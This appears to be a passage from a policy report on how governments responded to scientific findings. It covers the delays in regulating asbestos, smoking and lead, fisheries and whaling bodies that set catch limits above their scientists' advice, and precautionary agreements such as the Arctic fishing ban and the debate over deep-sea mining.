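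Merewether and Price examined 363 workers for the British government's *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs* (1930) and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter. It affected 66% of those with at least 20 years in the job and none of those with less than four. Britain issued the world's first asbestos dust regulations in 1931, but they covered only parts of manufacturing, and inspectors had brought two prosecutions under them by 1968.

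The link between asbestos and cancer took longer to establish. In 1955 Doll reported that long-serving workers at the Turner Brothers factory in Rochdale had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. In 1960 researchers in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, and found earlier asbestos exposure in all but two.

Irving Selikoff, an American doctor, wanted to study the workers at one asbestos plant, but the company refused him its records. He used trade union records instead to identify a cohort, a defined group of people whose health can be followed over time. Of 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years' exposure, 339 had asbestosis, and the lung cancer rate was seven times normal. The union records showed that people who installed asbestos were at even greater risk than those who manufactured it. By 1964 most experts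 accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

The International Labour Organisation's asbestos convention of 1986 banned blue asbestos and asbestos spraying, but employers could keep using white asbestos, or chrysotile, under controls. By then the World Health Organization's cancer agency had concluded that all three main types cause cancer and that no exposure was known to be safe. France banned asbestos in 1997 and Britain in 1999. Canada, which mined chrysotile, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost in 2001. The judges ruled that a government may base a health measure on a respected minority opinion, so France did not have to prove a scientific consensus. The United States banned the remaining uses of chrysotile only in 2024. In 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency said it would reconsider the ban, then dropped the plan within weeks.

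### How the dates change the answer

| Hazard | First authoritative finding | First binding rule | Delay | Delay with other dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 1950: Doll and Hill | 1965: British ban on television advertising | 15 years | 1 year from the American report of 1964; 55 years from 1950 to the treaty |
| Lead paint | 1892: an Australian doctor links ten poisoned children to paint | 1923: white lead convention in force | 31 years | 17 years to the first national bans in Europe; 79 years to the American ban on indoor use |
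| Leaded petrol | 1965: Patterson | 1973: American limits | 8 years | 48 years from the warnings of 1925; 56 years from 1965 to the last sales for cars |
| Asbestos (asbestosis) | 1930: Merewether and Price | 1931: British dust regulations | 1 year | 33 years from Deane's report |
| Asbestos (cancer) | 1955: Doll | 1984: British licensing rules and lower dust limits | 29 years | 44 years to the British ban |

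By the same rule, ozone took four years, from Molina and Rowland's paper to the American ban on most CFC sprays.

Counting the years from the first authoritative finding to the first binding rule can badly understate a delay. Independent scientists did little work on leaded petrol for 40 years, so the first authoritative finding dates from 1965 and the measured delay is only eight years. Even that date is debatable, because Patterson measured exposure, not illness. If the count starts with Needleman's 1979 study, which linked lead in children's teeth to lower intelligence scores, the American limits came before the finding. The measure also understates the delay when the first rule is weak. Britain appears to have acted on asbestosis within a year, but it hardly enforced the regulations.

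The starting date for lead paint is the least certain in the table, because ten sick children are weak evidence and doctors had already known for generations that lead poisoned painters. For smoking, 1950 is a better-supported starting date than 1964, because the tobacco companies knew how strong the early evidence was.

### Long latency

Mesothelioma appears on average about 40 years after first exposure to asbestos, and lung cancer from asbestos after 20 to 25 years. By the time researchers have measured the damage, factories have usually reduced their dust, and managers can claim that the new conditions are safe, which nobody can check for another 20 to 40 years. At the 1964 New York conference where Selikoff presented his results, another study suggested that the Rochdale factory might have completely eliminated its special hazards.

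The delay between exposure and disease did the most to hold back action on asbestos before the 1960s. Smoking made the damage even harder to see. In a later study of asbestos workers, asbestos alone raised the risk of lung cancer fivefold and smoking alone tenfold, but the two together raised it more than fiftyfold. This combined effect made it hard for doctors to say what had caused an individual worker's cancer.

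The slow onset of disease explains less of the delay in regulating tobacco. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, which helps explain why scientists found its link to smoking only in 1950, but not why governments then waited another 15 years to act. Slow onset also helped the industry's case for leaded petrol. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, argued in 1925 that 27 months of public use would already have revealed any poisonings.

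### Manufactured doubt

Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents. In 1953 a chemist at R.J. Reynolds reviewed the published research for the company and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In January 1954 Reynolds and other companies advertised in some 400 newspapers that there was no proof smoking caused the disease. In 1969 a Brown & Williamson executive wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". Politicians and smokers could put off a decision for as long as the science seemed unsettled, so the companies did not need to win the argument. Doubt did the most to delay tobacco rules, since the evidence was strong from the start and the companies spent heavily on disputing it.

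The makers of leaded petrol had more control over the research itself. General Motors paid for the Bureau of Mines' animal tests, on terms that let Ethyl comment on and approve drafts before publication. Hayhurst, who vouched for the product in an unsigned journal editorial, was a paid consultant to Ethyl. A week before the 1925 conference, he wrote privately that he agreed with a colleague who wanted to stop the public using lead, but that he feared progress could not continue under such restrictions. Industry control of research delayed limits on leaded petrol more than anything else did, because it left officials with almost no independent evidence.

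Asbestos companies behaved similarly. Turner Brothers' directors tried to suppress Doll's 1955 findings. Their own doctor had run three investigations that found no lung cancer problem, though he admitted his knowledge of statistics was "nil".

### Concentrated costs and substitutes

A ban costs a few firms a great deal, while each member of the public gains only a small reduction in risk, so the firms have more reason to organise. General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil all backed Ethyl. Turner Brothers made almost £9 million in profit in 1965, and into the 1970s it paid some widows of workers with asbestosis £1 a week. After 1964, when experts largely agreed about mesothelioma, the cost to firms delayed asbestos bans more than the disease's latency did. Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate that the Netherlands would have had about 34,000 fewer victims if it had banned asbestos in 1965 instead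 of 1993.

A lack of substitutes is a weaker explanation for the delay. In 1921 Midgley drove a car on petrol mixed with 30% alcohol and praised the fuel for preventing knock. Four years later, with the companies committed to lead, he and his boss denied that any alternative existed. Alcohol did cost more. Some American refineries insulated with mineral wool instead of asbestos in the 1940s. Substitutes for most uses of asbestos existed by the 1970s, but asbestos cartels slowed their spread. Tobacco is different, because many smokers were addicted and did not want a replacement.

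### The consensus rule and chrysotile

Under the Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals, in force since 2004, exporters of a listed chemical must respect each importing country's decision on whether to accept it. Delegates repeatedly pointed out that listing is not a ban, according to the United Nations' *Draft report of the Conference of the Parties to the Rotterdam Convention* (2025). An expert committee recommended listing chrysotile asbestos, and in 2006 the parties agreed that it met the criteria. But listing requires consensus, so one party's objection can block it.

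Which countries object to listing chrysotile asbestos has changed with their interests. In 2011 the objectors included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam (Insurance Journal, 2011). Canada's last asbestos mines closed that year, and it soon stopped objecting. *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33 countries and the European Union spoke in favour of listing at the May 2025 meeting. Russia and Kyrgyzstan replied that there was no evidence of harm from chrysotile, and Kyrgyzstan, India, Laos and Belarus cited its importance to their economies.

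Labour conventions avoid this veto because a two-thirds majority of delegates can adopt them, although they bind only the states that ratify them. In 2017 governments that opposed listing chrysotile blocked a proposal to let 75% of the parties to the Rotterdam Convention list a chemical, according to the campaigning magazine Hazards. In 2023 supporters of listing proposed a separate list for blocked chemicals, which would have applied only to countries that ratified it. The proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority it needed, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) records.

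The consensus rule is the main reason chrysotile has stayed off the list, but it does not explain any of the delay before 2006, and governments could still ban asbestos at home. Long deadlocks sometimes end. In 2025 the parties listed a form of the pesticide fenthion that had been on their agenda for ten years. Some delegates suspected that nobody still had a commercial interest in it, while one observer thought that advice on other ways to control the crop-eating birds it kills might have helped. Chrysotile remains unlisted in 2026, and the parties will consider it again at their next conference, due in 2027.

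## Fisheries and whaling bodies that overrode their own scientists

Fishing and whaling commissions have to set new limits every year or every few years, whereas the parties to the Rotterdam Convention can postpone a decision on asbestos from one conference to the next. A standing group of scientists advises each commission every time it sets limits. The advice is often a number of tonnes or animals, so governments receive a specific limit to adopt as well as a warning. For much of the past 75 years they have set limits above the advice, though the whaling commission once imposed a much stricter limit than its scientists had recommended.

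### From survey to catch limit

Research ships tow nets along fixed routes or count fish eggs, and samplers at ports measure the landed fish and work out their ages. Scientists then use a model to estimate how many fish must have been in the sea to produce those survey results and catches. The most important estimate is the spawning stock, the total weight of fish old enough to breed.

Scientists compare the size of the spawning stock with a limit below which the stock may produce too few young to replace itself. They also estimate the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that fleets can take every year without depleting the stock. In the north-east Atlantic, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) does this work and recommends a catch for the following year.

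Governments then choose the total allowable catch and divide it among themselves. In the European Union, the Commission consults fishing and environmental groups, negotiates with neighbours such as Norway and proposes limits. Fisheries ministers settle the limits in private over about three days each year, as Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues describe in *Landing the blame* (2016).

### The blue whale unit

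The International Whaling Commission, set up under a 1946 treaty, had to base its rules on scientific findings but also consider the interests of the whaling industry. It set the Antarctic catch limit in blue whale units, which measured whales by the oil they yielded. One unit equaled one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. In the early years the limit was 16,000 units a season.

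The ozone treaty also weights different gases by the damage they do and adds them up, which works because chlorine from any CFC does the same harm. Whale species are not interchangeable in this way. A fleet could rely on plentiful fin whales and still shoot every blue whale it met, so the unit gave the rarest species no protection. The commission also did not divide the total among countries, so each fleet raced to catch as much as possible before the season closed.

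By the late 1950s most of the commission's scientists thought that fin whales were declining too, but the Dutch biologist E. J. Slijper insisted that the evidence did not prove it. In 1960 the commission decided to appoint three experts in population dynamics from countries that did not hunt in the Antarctic, and the whaling countries agreed to bring the catch limit into line with the science by July 1964. This Committee of Three consisted of Douglas Chapman, Radway Allen and Sidney Holt, and John Gulland joined later.

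Scientists advising the International Whaling Commission reported in 1963 that hunters should stop killing blue whales and humpbacks, take far fewer fin whales, and have a separate limit for each species. The commission protected humpbacks and most blue whales but kept a single limit for all species combined, counted in blue whale units, and set it at 10,000 for the next season. The scientists forecast that the fleets would find only about 8,500 units. The fleets caught about 8,400, so the limit did not restrict the catch.

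For the following season the scientists proposed a limit of 4,000 units. The commission could not agree on any limit, and the whaling countries settled on 8,000 among themselves. They caught about 7,000. The commission abandoned the unit only in 1972. Doubt about the science cannot explain the 1964 decision, because the forecast had been accurate and the experts were independent. The companies had expensive ships with few other uses.

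### The moratorium and Hammond's resignation

In July 1982 the commission voted by 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Its Scientific Committee had not recommended this. Some committee members favoured a halt because the estimates were so uncertain, but others thought some stocks could sustain hunting. The commission's membership had more than doubled in ten years, and most of the new members did not hunt whales.

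The decision required a review by 1990, based on scientific advice. The Scientific Committee spent years designing a new way to calculate catch limits, the Revised Management Procedure. It needed only past catches and estimates of current numbers, and it allowed no hunting of a stock that had fallen below 54% of its original size. The scientists tested it in computer simulations of a century of whaling, using deliberately wrong data to check that it would still protect the whales.

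The scientific committee agreed on the procedure, but the whaling commission declined to adopt it in Kyoto in 1993. The committee's chairman, the British biologist Philip Hammond, resigned, asking what use a scientific committee was if the commission treated its unanimous recommendations with contempt. In 1994 the commission accepted the procedure but made its use depend on an inspection scheme that members have never agreed on.

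Opponents of whaling had some reason to insist on inspections, since Russian scientists revealed in the early 1990s that Soviet fleets had killed over 100,000 more whales than they had reported. But many governments opposed commercial whaling on principle and would probably have voted the same way even with perfect inspections. Haas's test fits this case well, because the cetologists revised their advice when they had better methods, while the campaigning governments kept their position. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial hunting in its own waters.

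### Atlantic bluefin tuna

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) manages bluefin, a large tuna that sells for high prices in Japan. World Fishing reported that in 2008 ICCAT's scientists found that fleets in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean were killing bluefin at more than three times the sustainable rate. The scientists advised a catch of 8,500 to 15,000 tonnes a year and warned of a possible collapse, according to The Independent's *Is this the end of the bluefin tuna?* (2008).

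That November in Marrakech, ICCAT's members set the 2009 limit at 22,000 tonnes, 47% above the top of the advised range. They planned to lower it to 19,950 tonnes in 2010 and 18,500 in 2011 (ICCAT 2008). EUbusiness reported that the European Commission defended the deal as a 30% cut in two years, with shorter seasons and tighter controls. In *Failure to Act May Push Bluefin Tuna to Extinction* (2008), IUCN's fisheries adviser accused governments of choosing to divide up a dwindling resource.

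Illegal fishing made the legal limit even less safe. That year, independent reviewers appointed by the tuna commission recommended that it suspend the fishery until members could prove they controlled their fleets. The European Community had exceeded its 2007 quota and had to give up 4,020 tonnes of future quota over four years.

A year later the members cut the 2010 limit to 13,500 tonnes, within the range their scientists had advised in 2008. They also shortened the season for large net vessels from two months to one and promised to close the fishery in 2011 if the scientists found a serious threat of collapse (ICCAT, 2009). The main change since Marrakech came from outside the commission, when Monaco proposed in October 2009 to ban international trade in bluefin under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. Japan and others had warned in 2008 that CITES might take over if the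 commission did not act, according to Tag-A-Giant (2008), an American research and conservation group. The CITES parties rejected the ban in March 2010, but the threat had made a high quota much riskier for the countries that sold tuna to Japan.

The stock recovered quickly. *Report of the Second Independent Performance Review* (Spencer, Maguire and Molenaar, 2016) states that the spawning stock had fallen to about 150,000 tonnes by 2005–06, and that scientists put it at 585,000 tonnes in 2013, the highest estimate since 1950. The reviewers credited tight monitoring as well as lower catch limits, but noted that the estimates were still uncertain. Spencer had led European Union delegations to fisheries commissions, so the review is partly an insider's assessment.

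The members showed less restraint as the stock recovered. In 2017 they agreed to raise the eastern limit to 36,000 tonnes by 2020. Scientists had said the limit would have to be 28,000 tonnes or lower for the stock to keep growing, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Backsliding by ICCAT Jeopardizes Future of Atlantic Fisheries* (2017). Other tuna have had less attention. In November 2026 the members again failed to agree on how to divide the yellowfin catch, although fleets had exceeded the total limit for 12 years, as Bylett reports in *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* (2026).

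### The gap in the European Union

Carpenter and colleagues measured how far European ministers departed from ICES advice between 2001 and 2015. They collected about 3,000 decisions on 47 kinds of fish, of which roughly half had advice they could compare. For each one they subtracted the advised catch from the agreed limit, then divided the total excess by the total advice:

average gap = sum of tonnes above advice ÷ sum of tonnes advised × 100

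EU ministers set catch limits an average of 20% above scientific advice, or about 471,000 tonnes a year, and exceeded the advice in about seven out of ten decisions. The gap shrank from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015 because ministers exceeded the advice by less, though about as often. These figures count a limit below the advice as a gap of zero, so a low limit on one stock does not offset a high limit on another. The researchers had to guess how ICES areas matched the EU's fishing areas because the Commission did not supply its method.

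The New Economics Foundation, a British think tank where Carpenter worked, continued the comparison for Atlantic limits and found an average gap of 13% for 2016 (New Economics Foundation, 2017). Its *Landing the blame* (2018) put the gap at 8% for 2017 and 9% for 2018, and *Landing the blame* (2020), the last of the series, put it at 10% for 2019 and 4% for 2020. These figures leave out the Baltic and deep-sea limits that ministers set separately, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

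The Union's reformed fisheries law required sustainable catch limits for all stocks by 2020, which may help explain the low final figure. In November 2026 the Commission proposed limits for 11 stocks for 2027, including a 35% cut for red seabream, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes sharp reductions in catches for vulnerable fish stocks by 2027* (2026). Ministers are due to decide in December.

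### The mackerel dispute

The European Union shares north-east Atlantic mackerel with Britain, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland, and Russia fishes it in international waters. ICES (2025) advised a catch of about 174,000 tonnes for 2026, 70% less than it had advised for 2025. It lowered the figure because the stock had shrunk and was below the limit level, which called for lighter fishing, and because a review of the assessment had changed the scientists' view of the stock.

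In November 2025 most members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission opposed a European Union proposal to follow the ICES advice, according to the European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025). Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroes then agreed on a total catch of 299,010 tonnes, 72% above the advised amount. Their shares, listed in the UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations*, add up to 79.45% of that total. Russia set a quota equal to another 22.5% of it, so the five countries claimed more than the whole total, not counting the European Union or Greenland. World Fishing reported that the Union based its provisional quota on a total of 156,921 tonnes, 90% of the ICES figure.

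Talks in March 2026 on how to share the catch made no progress. In August the fisheries commission limited Russia's catch in international waters to 1,495 tonnes and barred other members from refuelling ships that carried more, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). In October, European supermarkets pressed for a lasting agreement on mackerel and herring, as Sturgeon reports in *Retailers Warn Europe's Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing* (2026).

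Scientists advise a mackerel catch of just under 352,000 tonnes for 2027, twice what they advised for 2026 (Jonassen, *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*, 2026). NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) describes the same advice as an 11% cut. Both can be right if fleets are catching about 395,000 tonnes in 2026, since 352,000 is 11% less than that. Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, explains in *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026) that scientists now put the stock just above the critical limit, and that this makes a large difference to the advice.

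### Why governments override advice

A lower catch limit costs fishing crews money this year, while the larger catches it makes possible come later and may go to someone else. If a stock grows slowly, waiting may not pay at all. If a whale stock grows by 4% a year and money invested elsewhere earns 8%, a company makes more by killing the whales and investing the proceeds. This does not apply to fast-breeding fish, whose stocks can grow faster than most investments.

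Countries find it harder to limit their catch when they share a fish stock. A country with a tenth of the fishery that catches 1,000 extra tonnes keeps all the income and bears roughly a tenth of the later loss. European ministers avoid part of this problem by fixing each country's share in advance, but a minister who wants more fish for one country then has to raise the total for everyone. Carpenter and colleagues found that the countries facing the largest advised cuts tended to receive the limits furthest above the advice. Spain and Portugal, which would have had to cut their quotas by almost a quarter to follow the advice, received limits 37% above it on average.

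Governments can also leave these bodies or refuse to be bound by a rule. A member of the whaling commission that lodges an objection within 90 days is exempt from the rule, as Norway is from the moratorium. Turkey objected to its bluefin quota. Members who want an agreement therefore have to offer terms that the most reluctant country will accept. European Union catch limits were 24% above scientific advice for stocks shared heavily with outside countries and 19% above it for the rest. The difference is modest, so opt-outs cannot be the main reason the Union's limits exceed the advice.

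Uncertainty also gives governments room to choose the most convenient figure. Spencer and colleagues found the tuna commission reluctant to be cautious when estimates were very uncertain, and inclined to put off decisions until everyone agreed. In the whaling commission of the 1950s, one scientist's doubts helped keep the limit high, while in 1982 doubts about the estimates became an argument for ending commercial whaling. Uncertainty can thus be used to justify either higher or lower catches, and states have even banned commercial fishing in the central Arctic Ocean before anyone had properly assessed its stocks.

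### Harvest control rules

A harvest control rule fixes in advance how the catch will change with the size of the stock, so governments argue about the rule once instead of about the limit every year. In a common form, B is the spawning stock and F is the share of it that fleets may catch:

F = F_target, if B is at or above B_trigger

F = F_target × (B ÷ B_trigger), if B is between B_limit and B_trigger

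F = 0, if B is below B_limit

catch = F × B

Suppose the target share is 20%, the trigger is 2 million tonnes and the limit is 0.8 million.

| Spawning stock (tonnes) | Share fleets may catch | Catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000,000 | 20% | 600,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 20% | 400,000 |
| 1,500,000 | 15% | 225,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 700,000 | 0% | 0 |

When the stock falls from 2 million to 1 million tonnes, the catch falls by three quarters, because fleets take a smaller share of a smaller stock. Real rules usually use a fishing mortality rate for each age of fish, and many also limit how much the catch can change in one year. With a sharp limit level, a small revision of the stock estimate near that level can change the catch a lot, as with mackerel.

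There is little evidence that these rules reduce overriding, and most of it is indirect. The gap in the European Union narrowed after a 2002 reform introduced multi-year plans, but a legal deadline and recovering stocks could also explain the change. ICCAT adopted a rule for bluefin in 2022, when the stock had already recovered and members had to give up little to follow it. Governments willing to follow advice may also be the most willing to adopt a rule, which makes comparisons between stocks hard to interpret.

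Some rules have failed. The whaling commission adopted an early one in the mid-1970s, but its scientists often could not agree on the estimates it required. Norway, the Faroes and the European Union agreed on a long-term plan for mackerel in 2008, but it broke down when Iceland and then the Faroes set their own, larger quotas. ICES noted in 2025 that there was still no internationally agreed plan. For Norwegian spring-spawning herring, the coastal states accept the total catch that their rule produces, but they have not agreed on how to divide it since 2013, and their quotas add up to more than the total.

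## Regimes agreed before the science was settled

States can agree on precautionary regimes without a scientific consensus. In 2018 nine states and the European Union agreed not to fish commercially in the central Arctic Ocean, where nobody had assessed the stocks. By contrast, governments often allow larger catches than scientists advise, even in waters that researchers have studied for decades. Some theorists argue that uncertainty can even help states agree, because a government that cannot tell whether a rule will hurt it has less reason to resist.

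### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle holds that governments may, or must, act against a possible harm before scientists have proved it. It has roots in West German environmental policy of the 1970s, and its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. States agreed there that when the possible harm is serious or irreversible, governments must not put off cost-effective action to protect the environment just because the science is still uncertain. GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*, a commentary from a development research centre, calls this the first global codification of the approach. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had already referred to "precautionary measures" in 1987, but only for one hazard.

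Principle 15 is a weak form of precaution. It removes one excuse for delay but does not oblige any government to act, and a minister can still argue that a threat is not serious or that a measure costs too much. The strong form reverses the burden of proof, so an activity may not go ahead until its proponents show that it is safe enough. The UN General Assembly came close to this in its 1982 World Charter for Nature, under which activities should not proceed if their possible harmful effects are not fully understood.

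The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form gives no guidance, because a ban carries risks too. Banning a crop that resists insects might protect wild plants but lead farmers to spray more insecticide. Defenders usually reply by limiting the strong form to harms that would be catastrophic or impossible to reverse.

### Weather weapons and radioactive waste

Between 1967 and 1972 American aircraft flew about 2,600 sorties to seed clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route to the south, to increase rainfall and make the roads impassable. In 1974 defence officials told the US Senate that rainfall might have risen by up to 30% in limited areas, but they could not verify this. Scientists knew even less about whether anyone could steer a hurricane or set off an earthquake.

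Under the Environmental Modification Convention of 1977, states agreed not to use environmental modification techniques against one another if the effects would be "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" to mean months, and "severe" to mean serious harm to people or resources. Peaceful weather modification remained legal. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had presented identical drafts in 1975, gave up little because neither had a reliable weapon of this kind and the threshold still allowed smaller operations. The United States had already renounced hostile climate modification in 1972, even if it later proved feasible.

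The ban on dumping radioactive waste at sea was a greater burden for some states. The London Convention of 1972 banned dumping highly radioactive waste but allowed states to dump less radioactive waste with a permit, and Britain, Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland sank drums of it in the north-east Atlantic until 1982. Researchers could not predict exactly how radioactivity would move from the deep seabed over centuries, but nobody had found serious harm to people.

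In February 1983 the Pacific island states of Nauru and Kiribati proposed a ban on dumping the waste at sea. The parties instead voted 19 to 6, with five abstentions, for a Spanish proposal to stop dumping for two years while experts reviewed the practice. The decision was not binding. Britain voted against it and planned to continue dumping, but transport unions refused to handle the waste. The experts reported in 1985 that they saw no scientific reason to treat disposal at sea differently from other accepted methods. The parties then extended the moratorium indefinitely and asked for studies of the social, economic and legal questions.

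In November 1993 the parties voted to make the ban binding, with 37 in favour and five abstaining, including Britain, France and Russia. A month earlier a Russian naval ship had dumped liquid waste in the Sea of Japan. Japan, which had wanted to keep the option of dumping, protested and then backed the ban. Britain, the largest dumper in the north-east Atlantic, had to keep its waste on land. Russia lacked treatment plants and did not accept the ban until 2005.

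### Modified crops and Arctic fish

The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 covers living organisms modified with modern biotechnology. Negotiators did not know whether modified crops would pass their new genes to wild relatives or harm other species, and experts disagreed about how likely this was. Under the protocol, an exporter must notify the importing country before first sending modified seeds, fish or other organisms for release into the environment. The importing country assesses the risk and may refuse the import even if the extent of the harm is scientifically uncertain. This is a weak form of precaution because it permits refusal without requiring it.

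Six exporting countries, known as the Miami Group, blocked an earlier draft in 1999. Three of them, the United States, Argentina and Canada, grew about 99% of the world's modified crops that year, according to ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology. The Miami Group won a lighter procedure for grain meant for food, animal feed or processing, which made up most of the trade. None of those three countries, which had the most to lose, has become a party, and neither has Australia. Their exporters still bear part of the cost because they have to satisfy importers in countries that have joined.

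About 2.8 million square kilometres of the central Arctic Ocean lie beyond any country's fishing zone, and melting ice had opened part of this area. Nobody had fished there commercially, and scientists did not know which species might move in as the water warmed. Governments knew that in the international waters of the Bering Sea, fleets from several countries had fished pollock until the stock collapsed around 1992.

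The five states with Arctic coasts agreed in 2015 to keep their own fleets out of the high seas of the central Arctic Ocean. They then brought in Iceland, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union. The 2018 agreement took effect in 2021 and bans commercial fishing there for 16 years, with five-year extensions unless a party objects. The parties also set up a joint research programme, and they may allow exploratory fishing under agreed rules. No company had boats, crews or markets that depended on the area, so the parties gave up only a future opportunity.

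### The veil of uncertainty

The political scientist Oran Young argued in 1989 that uncertainty can help states form regimes. Governments negotiating long-term rules rarely know how the rules will affect them years later, so they have reason to choose arrangements they could accept whatever position they end up in. The argument resembles the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it.

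The economists Seong-lin Na and Hyun Song Shin modelled this idea in 1998. In their model, three countries look identical at first, but scientists later discover that some gain more than others from reducing pollution. If the countries negotiate before the discovery, all three can join the agreement. If they wait, those that learn they will gain little have less reason to join, and the countries do worse on average.

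A simpler example shows why. Suppose two countries, East and West, are considering a ban on a new activity. If they allow it, one of them will gain $60 million and the other will suffer $100 million in damage, and at first each has an even chance of being the winner. Without a ban, each country can expect:

(0.5 × $60 million) − (0.5 × $100 million) = −$20 million

| | Before the winner is known | After West turns out to be the winner |
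|---|---|---|
| East without a ban | −$20 million | −$100 million |
| West without a ban | −$20 million | +$60 million |
| Either country with a ban | 0 | 0 |
| Result | Both sign | West refuses |

The two countries do not need to be completely ignorant. Let p be a country's estimate of its own chance of winning, G the winner's gain and D the loser's damage. The country prefers a ban if:

p × G < (1 − p) × D, or p < D ÷ (G + D)

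Here that means p < 100 ÷ 160, or 62.5%. West would still sign if it thought it had a 60% chance of winning. If both countries were overconfident and each put its chance at 70%, neither would sign.

Uncertainty also does not help if the activity is worth more than the damage it does. If the gain were $140 million instead of $60 million, each country would expect to gain $20 million without a ban, and both would refuse one. In the original example, the countries could still agree after learning who would win, because East could pay West $80 million to accept a ban and both would be better off. Later models by the economists Michael Finus and Pedro Pintassilgo suggest that such payments can reduce the harm that better information does to cooperation. But East has to raise the money, and West has an incentive to exaggerate what it is giving up.

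The effect of uncertainty on cooperation depends on what is uncertain. In the model, countries do not know who will gain most. Cooperation collapsed in Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold experiments, where players instead did not know how much the group had to contribute.

### Whether the agreements were simply cheap

A simpler explanation is that states agreed early because the rules required them to give up very little. Both explanations predict agreement when nobody has yet invested in an activity. Their predictions differ when governments know who will lose, or when the stakes are high but nobody knows who will.

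| Agreement | Could states tell who would lose? | Cost to the states it bound |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental modification, 1977 | Partly, since few states had any such programme | Very low |
| Radioactive dumping, 1983 and 1993 | Yes: Britain, and later Russia | Moderate, since they had to store or treat the waste on land |
| Cartagena Protocol, 2000 | Yes: the main crop exporters | Low, because most of the main exporters stayed out |
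| Central Arctic fishing, 2018 | No | Very low at the time |

Only the Arctic agreement clearly fits Young's argument, and low cost explains it just as well. Low cost also explains the 1977 convention. It explains the Cartagena Protocol because the main exporters stayed out, and the 1982 whaling moratorium because most of the newer members that supported it had no whaling industry. None of the four made states accept a large cost without knowing how it would be distributed, which would be the best evidence for the veil.

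Neither explanation fits the dumping ban well. Britain knew it would lose, and the alternative to dumping cost money. Island states and a majority vote put pressure on the dumpers, unions stopped the ships, and Russia's dumping changed Japan's position. Still, the sums were small next to those in energy or farming.

The two explanations also overlap. Governments gave up little by agreeing to the Arctic ban, partly because no fleet had arrived yet. Once companies have bought ships and governments have promised jobs, the same ban causes greater losses and the losers are easier to identify.

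### Deep-sea mining

More money is at stake on the deep seabed. Potato-sized nodules containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on the floor of the Pacific, especially in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction is the common heritage of humankind, and the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica regulates mining there. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group. The Authority adopted its first exploration rules in 2000 but has not finished the rules for commercial mining.

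Scientists do not know how far mining would spread clouds of sediment, or how long life on the seabed would take to recover. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) reports that 46 countries are calling for a moratorium or precautionary pause. Other members want to finish the rules quickly. At the July meeting, Vanuatu asked the Authority's Assembly to consider whether the evidence was adequate. Delegates distinguished the "best available science" from "sufficient" evidence but reached no consensus.

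The economic winners and losers are easier to identify than the ecological damage. Contractors have surveyed their areas, and countries that mine the same metals on land expect to lose income. Delegates are discussing compensation for those countries, while some doubt that mining will earn the Authority much to share. Young's argument would predict the deadlock, because the veil of uncertainty no longer covers the economic stakes, even though the science remains unsettled. The low-cost reading predicts it too, since contractors have already spent money on exploration. In 2022, however, France called for a ban and Germany for a pause, although public institutes in both countries hold exploration contracts. This counts a little against the low-cost reading, but neither country was giving up an existing industry.

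The United States never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under a 1980 American law, including licences for the international seabed. The government later certified that an exploration application from The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, met the law's requirements. Conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September 2026, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), objecting that officials had not published the studies behind the application. In early November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December on its exploration licence and its commercial mining permit, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

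Russia and China supported asking the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for an opinion on mining outside the Authority. Other members thought the questions needed more work, and the Assembly will return to the matter in 2027. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) argues that customary law still obliges the United States to prevent pollution and assess environmental effects before mining, because sediment can spread beyond the licensed area. It also identifies a gap in the 1972 dumping treaty, which excludes waste from seabed mining because states assumed that a seabed regime would cover it.

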